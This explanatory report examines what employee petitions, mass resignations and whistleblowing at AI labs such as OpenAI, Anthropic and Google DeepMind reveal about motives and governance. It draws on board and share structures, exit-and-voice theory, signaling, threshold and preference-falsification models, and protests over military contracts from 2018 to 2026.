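# What employee petitions and mass resignations reveal about AI lab governance

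## AI labs, their boards and the power of their employees

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2018, employees of these and similar companies have signed protest letters, threatened to quit together, resigned in public and accused their employers of punishing people who speak up. Such steps are collective action when employees take them together to change what their employer or a government does. Outsiders pay attention because these employees work on systems that few others can inspect. But employees may act because they judge the work unsafe, are attached to a leader or colleagues, or have money at stake, and outsiders often can't tell which from the act alone. Telling these motives apart requires some knowledge of who controls the labs, how they pay people, and what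 an employee risks or loses by joining each kind of protest.

### Why a few hundred researchers have leverage

Leading researchers who leave an AI lab in protest are much harder to replace than employees at most companies. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and work on the next one stalls without them. Rival labs want the same people, so a researcher who quits can expect another offer quickly, and a competitor then gains the work the lab has lost. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, for example, left OpenAI and founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021.

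Pay is a rough measure of how scarce top AI researchers are. Competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

It is harder to establish how often this leverage changes a decision. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the labs said that executives had also adapted to a political backlash against AI. These accounts could all be true, though employees have some reason to overrate their own part. Scarcity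 does not protect every employee, either. That same week, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive, and who owns what

Under ordinary company law, a board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Control of a lab therefore depends largely on who picks the directors.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Investors and employees had claims on the subsidiary's profits up to a cap, and any profits beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss Altman without the consent of any investor or employee.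 It did so in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

A restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that employees, investors and the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, all hold regular equity in OpenAI Group. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

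The nonprofit formally kept the power it used in 2023, but its board overlaps heavily with the Group's. Seven of the eight Foundation directors whom OpenAI lists, including Altman, also took seats on the Group's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends the Group's board without a vote. A second director was due to give up their Group vote within a year. Even then, a Foundation board that wanted to overrule the Group would consist mostly of the Group's own directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, presumed that the deal had gutted much of the nonprofit's control. OpenAI says the Foundation remains in charge.

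Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, separates the choice of most directors from ownership through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no claim on the company's profits through the trust's share. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. By October 2026 they had the right to fill four of seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. This left the trust with three of six sitting directors, short of a majority, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the chief executive could break a tied vote.

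Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026 and began trading on November 19. The filing set up several classes of stock:

- Class A is the ordinary share that the public can buy. All Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of the general shareholder vote.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company of the seven co-founders. It carries the other 50.1 percent and no claim on profits.
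- Class T is the trust's single share, with which the trustees elect the board majority.
- Class N earns the same profits as Class A but has almost no voting rights. Amazon and Google hold their stakes in this form, 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company respectively, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported.

Anthropic's founders can choose three directors and the trustees four. If the trust fills all its seats, its directors could dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes, and neither the founders nor the public could vote those directors out. The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the founders' special vote survives even if they give away nearly all their stock. It ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for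 90 days.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. The head of DeepMind answers to Alphabet's management, and Alphabet's board decides who leads that management. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own Class B shares with ten votes each. According to Alphabet's annual proxy statement (Alphabet, 2026), Page holds 27.4 percent of all votes and Brin holds 25.3 percent. Together they can outvote all other shareholders, although they own only about 11 percent of the shares that can vote.

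Employees cannot vote to remove or reinstate a chief executive at any of the three companies. Many of them own stock, but the deciding votes belong to a foundation's directors, a few trustees, or the founders. Employees can still make the people who hold those votes face serious consequences for a decision.

### How shares become pay, and pay becomes cash

Labs pay researchers partly in shares, usually as restricted stock units. Each unit is a promise to deliver one share once it vests, meaning once the employee has met a condition, most often staying for a set time. If a lab grants 4,000 units that vest evenly over four years, an employee who resigns after one year normally keeps 1,000 and forfeits 3,000. Even a researcher with a rival offer may therefore give up a great deal by leaving.

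OpenAI long used a variant called "profit participation units", which Victor and Woo described in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* as essentially rights to future profits. The company has since converted these units into common stock and often makes newer grants as restricted stock units, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide for employees by the wealth adviser Aspiriant.

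Google's employees can sell vested shares on the stock exchange, but the staff of an unlisted company usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organized sale in which investors buy shares from employees. In OpenAI's tender offer of December 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, the price in OpenAI's latest funding round. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* that about 400 current and former employees qualified because they had received their units more than two years earlier. They had until December 24 to decide, and each could offer up to $10 million of vested stock, or roughly 47,600 shares. If employees offered more than SoftBank wanted, current staff had priority, and former staff could count on selling only $2 million.

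OpenAI has considerable control over when its current and former employees can sell their units and on what terms. Its earlier offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalized those who joined competitors, until the company loosened the rules in 2024. Under the old rules, a researcher who resigned in protest risked losing unvested units and the chance to sell vested ones.

A stock-market listing weakens that hold, though not at once, since lock-up agreements often bar insiders from selling for a period. Anthropic let staff sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026), so its employees still depend on tender offers.

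### What employees can do, and what it costs them

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between voice, which means trying to change an organization from inside, and exit, which means leaving it. Most employee action at AI labs is voice, exit or a mixture of the two.

A petition is a form of voice in which signers ask an employer or a government to change a decision. Each signer is named and may lose some goodwill from managers, but this risk shrinks as more people sign. In a reinstatement petition, signers ask for a dismissed person to get their post back.

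A threat to resign adds a consequence to a demand, because employees may leave if the employer refuses. They lose little if the employer gives in. If it refuses, they must either leave and accept everything they lose by doing so, or stay and lose credibility.

Resigning does not by itself make a demand of the company. It costs the employee salary and unvested shares, less whatever the next employer pays. Many people who resign also make a public statement, which makes their exit a kind of voice. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts how Alex Turner spent months trying to stop Google from signing an AI agreement with the Pentagon, lobbying senior colleagues and eventually messaging the chief executive, and left after the company signed. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, went on to urge researchers at other labs to consider following him.

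A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator, a court or a board, and asks for an investigation or a remedy. Whistleblowers can face worse consequences than employees who protest in other ways. They may lose their jobs, owe legal fees, and struggle to find work in a small industry where everyone knows who spoke.

Strikers stop work but keep their claim to their jobs. They usually want better terms or an end to conduct they consider unlawful, and they lose wages while the strike lasts. In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies authorized a strike, according to *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (The News International, 2026). They work for staffing agencies, and their action is little evidence of what researchers think of AI.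 Staff closer to the research are trying to unionize at Google DeepMind in London, where organizers want a contractual right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). That right would let an employee object to a project without having to quit.

### Three possible motives

Safety judgment is an employee's belief about whether AI is being developed safely, based on what they know of the work. Coxon gave this kind of reason when he said that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (PBS, 2026).

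Loyalty is attachment to a leader, colleagues or the organization. A loyal employee might sign a petition to reinstate a manager they admire. A financial stake is what a person could gain or lose in pay, shares or future earnings. Another employee might sign the same petition because the manager's dismissal threatens an upcoming share sale.

One person can have all three motives. A researcher may believe that their lab is the most careful one, like the people there, and own stock that would collapse if everyone left. Each is a reason to sign the same letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, expressed two of the motives in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that fear among employees would weaken safety work, and wrote that the company's mission had been "central to our lives". Some objections fit these categories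 less well. Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her reasons with fears of an AI apocalypse. She was concerned about who uses the technology and for what, which is at most related to safety judgment.

### Main episodes, 2018 to 2026

- April 2018: Thousands of Google employees sign a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone footage.
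- December 2020: Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, leaves after a dispute over a research paper; she says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.
- February 2021: Google dismisses the team's other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, as reported by Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*.
- October 2021: Google and Amazon employees publish a letter against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.
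- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, most employees threaten to leave, and he returns.
- April 2024: Google dismisses dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, leave the company.
- June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the "Right to Warn" letter.
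- September 2024: More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies support California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.
- January 2026: OpenAI dismisses the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, alleging sexual discrimination, which she denies, according to Tech Brew (2026).
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) records.
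- June 2026: Devin Kim sues xAI, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).
- July 2026: More than 1,000 AI company employees back the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, 394 of them from OpenAI by the count of Korbak and colleagues.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and several colleagues who remain there endorse his concerns.
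- October 2026: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni dispute OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them, as reported by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- October 2026: Sofia Liguori's resignation from Google DeepMind becomes public.
- November 2026: Two unions ask a UK government body to trigger a ballot at Google DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

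## What a signature or a resignation can show in principle

Employees who sign a letter or resign usually know why, but a board member or journalist sees only the act and has to infer the motive. Most of the theory that helps with this dates from 1970 to 1989 and was developed with railways, job applicants, riots and revolutions in mind.

### Speaking up, leaving and threatening to leave

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes when people leave (exit) and when they speak up (voice) if an organization they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. He generally treated exit as easy, since a dissatisfied customer can buy another brand, while voice takes time and effort and may achieve nothing. So people tend to speak up when they think they have a fair chance of changing something, and to leave when they don't or when a good alternative is available.

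The members of an organization who care most about quality often notice a decline first. If they also have somewhere better to go, they leave first, and the organization loses the people most likely to criticize it. If a lab's most worried safety researchers all move to a competitor, its managers may hear less criticism even though the lab is no safer.

Loyalty makes members delay exit longer than the state of the organization would justify, and they often spend the extra time trying to improve it. They can stay too long. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, partly because they thought they could prevent something worse. A safety researcher who expects a less careful replacement has the same reason to stay.

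Managers take a complaint more seriously if they believe the person complaining might leave. Hirschman expected threats to leave mainly from loyal members, since someone without loyalty would just go. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach treats the situation as a kind of bargain. In the model, exit and voice both involve losses, leaders can prevent exit by changing policy, and members who have a voice get a share of the gain from preventing it. If a walkout would cost a lab $10 billion and giving in would cost it $1 billion, giving in saves $9 billion, so the leaders will probably concede. But if they do, nobody leaves, and observers never learn how many of the people who threatened to go meant it.

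Hirschman's scheme has critics, and Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, examined its internal logic in detail. One difficulty is that exit and voice aren't really alternatives, because people can speak up or keep quiet whether they stay or leave. Alex Turner spoke up at Google DeepMind and then left, while many people leave a job without saying anything.

Lab employees may also find it easier to speak up than to leave, the reverse of the usual case in Hirschman's account. Signing a letter can take a minute, while quitting can mean forfeiting a fortune in shares.

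### Why the cost of an act matters

Someone with no safety concerns can sign a safety letter as easily as someone with many. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a person's choices reveal something an observer can't see directly. His main case was an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity.

In Spence's example, applicants are worth either 1 or 2 to the employer. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive type *y* and the more productive type only *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Each type then compares the two options:

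- The less productive type skips education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1.
- The more productive type gets it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1.

Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, the less productive applicant would net 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while the more productive one would net 1.25 by studying. The employer can tell them apart, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If education cost both types the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

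A resignation can separate people in the same way. Suppose two researchers would each forfeit $1 million in unvested shares by quitting. One thinks the lab is reckless and would pay up to $1.5 million to stop contributing to it. The other is a little bored and would pay up to $100,000 to leave. Only the worried researcher quits. Both would quit if leaving cost $50,000, and neither would if it cost $2 million. An observer can therefore tell them apart by who resigns only if quitting costs between $100,000 and $1.5 million.

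A person who has already sold $20 million of stock may barely notice losing another million, and a rival's signing bonus can cancel the loss. The loss reported in a headline is therefore a poor measure of sacrifice unless one also knows how much money the person still had and what the next employer paid.

An expensive exit can also leave the motive unclear. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability and not another. Forfeiting $1 million in shares shows that a researcher badly wanted to leave, but not whether the reason was a safety problem or a manager they couldn't stand.

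In Spence's model of job market signaling, employers hire repeatedly, eventually learn how good each worker is, and correct their beliefs about what education indicates. People watching AI labs have much less opportunity to learn this way. A board that reads a resignation as a warning may not learn for years, if ever, whether the warning was right.

### How far one act should move an observer

A likelihood ratio puts a number on how much an act should change an observer's mind. For safety concerns, the ratio is

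P(action if staff have seen a serious failing) / P(action if they have not).

The observer starts with some probability that staff have seen a serious failing, turns it into odds, and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

In one invented case, managers have endorsed a safety letter, so employees risk nothing by signing it. A given employee would sign with probability 0.9 if there were a failing and 0.6 if there weren't. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds of a failing from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability to 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. In a second invented case, an employee resigns and forfeits shares. Few people would do this even after seeing a failing (probability 0.10), but far fewer would do it otherwise (0.01). The ratio is 10, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5 and the probability to 2.5/3.5, or about 71%.

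| Act | If failing | If no failing | Ratio | Probability if the act happens | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing an endorsed letter | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Resigning and forfeiting shares | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 71% | 19% |

The last column shows that a refusal to sign is quite reassuring if signing has no downside and nearly everyone with a concern would do it. The fact that a particular researcher hasn't resigned provides almost no reassurance, since nine in ten wouldn't resign even if they had seen something serious.

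These results depend on inputs that outsiders mostly have to guess. Suppose rivals hire so aggressively that 5% of researchers would make the same sacrifice to leave even if there were no failing. The ratio for a resignation then falls from 10 to 2, and the probability reaches only 33%. Honest mistakes also weaken the evidence. A researcher who resigns over a misread test result has made a real sacrifice, but because there was no failing, the case belongs in the ratio's denominator. The sacrifice is evidence that the person is sincere, but whether they are right depends on what they could see and how well they understood it.

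### How one person can change what a hundred do

Employees look at who else has signed, because a manager can punish one critic more easily than several hundred. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyzes such decisions by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

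Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

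If someone whose threshold is 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the same person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. A petition can likewise end up nearly unanimous because of a small difference in one employee's willingness to sign.

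In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share who have joined by round *t*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. For example, if 60% have joined by one round, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next. The process stops when the share no longer changes.

Granovetter found a similar result with a normal distribution (a bell curve), so it doesn't depend on the artificial row of thresholds from 0 to 99. He used an average threshold of 25 in a crowd of 100. As the spread around that average widens, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, even though the average threshold stays the same.

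Chance could also leave two labs whose staff hold the same views with very different petitions. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. He calculated that more than half of these crowds would produce one rioter or none, because they happened to lack someone willing to go first or second.

Friendships can affect whether a person joins. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 of 100 people have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. If 20 of the 100 are friends and 15 of those friends have joined, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Members of a close-knit research team could join this way while the rest of the company is still hesitating.

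An experiment described in Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* offers some support for such sudden changes. In it, a committed minority tried to change the behavior of a larger group. In one case, a minority that had won no converts succeeded after adding a single person. A minority of 22 or 23 percent can look like a failure when it is close to winning, and neither its members nor a board that counts them can tell. But the participants weren't risking their jobs, so the 25 percent figure shouldn't carry over to a petition against an employer.

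### Why 700 signatures are not 700 reports

More than 700 OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, but their signatures are not 700 separate pieces of evidence. When reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If each signature on a safety letter had a ratio of 1.5, ten independent signatures would have a combined ratio of about 58 and would raise a 20% prior to roughly 94%. Seven hundred would have a combined ratio of about 10 to the power of 123, which implies more certainty than anyone should have about any claim.

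Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one accounts for the signatures already on the page. In Granovetter's chain, the person with threshold 40 joins once 40 others have. If that threshold is the same whether or not there has been a safety failing, the person's signature has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence beyond the 40 before it.

People can also act together without watching each other. Granovetter borrowed an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower because they are responding to the rain. Many umbrellas are very good evidence of rain if each person felt the drops, but if they all heard the same forecast, the umbrellas are evidence of one forecast. Similarly, signatures from employees who each worked on a failed safety test are better evidence of a safety problem than signatures from employees who heard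 about the test at one company meeting. Employees could also all be responding to a pending share sale, in which case their signatures would be good evidence of something other than a safety problem.

A large letter is still some evidence of a failing, because a real failing might lower many people's thresholds for signing at once and so make a cascade more likely. An observer can account for this by assigning one likelihood ratio to the whole letter. If a large letter is three times as likely when there has been a failing as when there hasn't, a 20% prior probability of a failing rises to about 43%, whether the letter has 300 names or 700.

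The order in which people sign can be more informative than the total. Granovetter suggested estimating each person's threshold from the number who acted before them, although he warned that imperfect information and chance would blur the estimate. The first ten people to sign a risky letter do so without the protection of a large group. People who still refuse after 95% of their colleagues have signed are resisting pressure that most late signers did not resist.

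We can't infer what people believe from their thresholds, even if we measure those thresholds correctly. Granovetter cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it was right to break the law or even particularly want to. Each joined in because he would have lost status by refusing once the others had started.

### People who hide what they think

The boys' behavior is an example of what Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called preference falsification. His later book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines this as choosing "a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they express.

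In Kuran's model, people choose a public position by adding up its effects on their reputation and their integrity. The effects on reputation are the rewards and punishments for supporting a side, and the rewards grow with the number of people on that side. Integrity suffers more the further a person's public position is from their private one. People leave the outcome out of the calculation because a single person hardly affects it.

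This can produce a calm that is easily misread. In one version of the model, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, privately wants the opposition's entire program, yet nobody supports the opposition in public. If people expected more than 15% to support it publicly, everyone would do so. Kuran's historical cases include Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before his rule ended.

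Employees who fear retaliation may therefore stay silent about a problem that many of them have noticed. In the example of the endorsed letter, a refusal to sign lowered the probability of a failing from 20% to 6%. If managers instead opposed the letter, fear might cut the chance of signing to a tenth of what it was, or 0.09 with a failing and 0.06 without. A signature would still be 1.5 times as likely with a failing as without, but a refusal would lower the probability of a failing only to about 19.5%, so silence would no longer be reassuring. A letter with very few signatures from a frightened workforce may also be stronger evidence than its size suggests, if the people who signed were those who cared most about being honest.

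Pressure can also lead people to sign. Once most of a team has signed a letter supporting a leader, a member who privately welcomed the leader's dismissal may sign too, to avoid having to explain why they didn't.

Later recollections don't fully solve the problem. Kuran argued that historians of revolution overestimate what the participants could have known, because people project later knowledge into the past. A former employee who recalls that "everyone knew" about a safety problem may be doing the same, so their messages from the time are better evidence.

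### What each motive predicts

Loyalty, financial stakes and judgments about safety each affect who has reason to sign or resign, and when. The table shows what one would expect if only one of these motives were at work.

| Motive | Who acts | When | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judgment | People whose work lets them see the risk, including some who like the leader and some who own a lot of stock | After a test result, an incident or a decision about safety | Some accept a large loss, even if few others join them |
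| Loyalty | People close to the leader or team in question, whatever their job | Soon after a dismissal or an attack on that person; late, if the act would harm them | Some accept a loss to support or follow the person, but they are slow to criticize them |
| Financial stake | People with the most to gain or lose, especially in shares they can't yet sell | Petitions before a threatened share sale; resignations after shares vest or a sale closes | Little, unless the expected gain is larger |

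The last row needs care because a large stake doesn't give a selfish employee much reason to sign. Suppose someone owns $2 million of shares that will become worthless if a petition fails, and their signature raises its chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point. Signing is worth $200 to them. They might sign if it takes a minute and nobody minds, but they wouldn't risk their job for it. If employees had only a financial motive, we would therefore expect many names on a safe letter and few on a dangerous one. Pressure from colleagues can change this by making employees worse off if they don't sign.

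A single signature has as little effect on safety as on a share price. But a person who acts from conviction also gains what Kuran called integrity, whether or not the petition succeeds. Similarly, a person who acts from loyalty may value standing by a colleague even if it changes nothing. Acts that involve personal sacrifice are therefore better evidence of conviction or loyalty than of greed, unless the person is leaving for a better-paid job.

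Some patterns fit more than one row. A researcher who resigns a week after selling shares may have cared only about the money, or may have worried for a year and waited until they could afford to leave. Long-serving employees usually own more stock and have known the leader longer, so either loyalty or money could explain a letter signed mostly by them. A case is more informative when the motives favor different actions. For example, a safety researcher might give up shares to criticize a leader they admire, even though loyalty and money were both reasons to stay quiet.

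## Protest letters about military and surveillance work, 2018 to 2026

Employees who sign a letter against a military contract are asking their employer to turn down money, and a little of that money would be their own if they hold shares. These letters therefore test the financial motive fairly directly, though they reveal less about the other two. Google's staff organized the first large protest of this kind in 2018, and none of the later ones achieved as much.

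### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google began working on Project Maven in 2017. The Pentagon wanted software that could pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage, which analysts otherwise had to watch themselves. Google told employees that its part was not for offensive use. It also told them that the work was worth about $9 million, though leaked company emails included much higher projections. The Pentagon used the analysis in its targeting work, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

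In April 2018, Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Roughly 4,000 people signed, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

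Days later the company published its AI Principles, in which it said it would not pursue weapons whose main purpose is to injure people or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The signers had asked for more, and Google said it would go on working with the military in other areas. Still, Turner credits the principles with Google's decision later that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

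The protest changed which companies analyzed footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven, but the project continued. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

Google dropped its pledge after less than seven years. On February 4, 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing revised principles without the two prohibitions. Google would now ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner replied that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and that a promise to weigh each case does not prevent them from doing so.

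The protest also had effects that lasted longer than the pledge. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven under pressure from its staff. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google cracked down on internal communication afterwards. She said it closed many mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organize.

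### Protests over Israeli military use

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centers in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. The contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google would apparently have had to break the contract to withdraw from Nimbus, or even to cut off the Israeli military alone, whereas it could end its part in Maven by letting a contract lapse.

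Google says that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Breese notes that training materials leaked in 2022 showed that a full suite of Google's AI tools, including face detection and object tracking, was available to Israeli departments such as the Ministry of Defense.

The first employee letter against Nimbus, in October 2021, had more than 90 signers at Google and more than 300 at Amazon. They withheld their names because they feared retaliation. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. By the organizers' count, it dismissed about 50 in all. Google said the dismissed employees had disrupted colleagues' work, but the organizers said some of them had not taken part.

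About a month after the dismissals, roughly 200 Google DeepMind employees, around 5 percent of the lab, signed an internal letter that Time magazine later made public. They wanted leaders to investigate military use of DeepMind's technology, cut off military users and set up a body to prevent such use in future. They appealed to the company's own AI Principles and said their concern was not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict. That August, several employees told Time they had received no meaningful response.

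Microsoft's employees got further, at least with one customer. A campaign called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, demanded that the company end its contracts with the Israeli military. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It fired several employees who disrupted company events or, in August, occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. That same month, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a second review, found evidence for parts of the report, and in September cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Its other contracts with the ministry continued.

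Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, while the campaigners credited their own pressure. Microsoft already had a rule against the mass surveillance of civilians, and the journalists had produced evidence that a customer was breaking it. Petitioners have an easier case when they ask a company to enforce its own rule than when they ask for a new one. That may be one reason Google's staff cared so much about the removal of its written prohibitions.

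### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The largest joint protest by employees of rival labs arose from a dispute between a third company, Anthropic, and the Pentagon. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, but their contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26. These dates come from the later court opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

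The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" was circulating at Google and OpenAI that same day. Its signers said the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies for what Anthropic had refused, and trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and continue to refuse permission to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people autonomously without human oversight. They also objected to a threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private companies' output, against Anthropic.

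The organizers said they had no affiliation with any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that each signer currently worked at Google or OpenAI, and let signers keep their names off the public list. About half chose to appear by name, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The count rose quickly:

| When | Google | OpenAI | Total |
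|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, late afternoon in California | More than 160 | More than 40 | More than 200 |
| About February 27 | Almost 400 | The rest | More than 450 |
| February 28 | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| March 10 | – | – | Nearly 900 |

The first row is from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* and the third is from Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Axios put Alphabet's workforce at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000. On those figures, about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's staff and at least 0.9 percent of OpenAI's had signed by February 28. Most people at Alphabet don't build AI models, so a larger share of those who do must have signed.

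The signers were trying to overcome the kind of silence that Kuran described. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A verified but anonymous signature suits that purpose. Signing this way carries little risk, so it is weak evidence of how strongly the signers feel. But it protects them from their managers, which makes it closer to a secret ballot than a public petition is. Unlike in a ballot, nobody collected the names of employees who disagreed.

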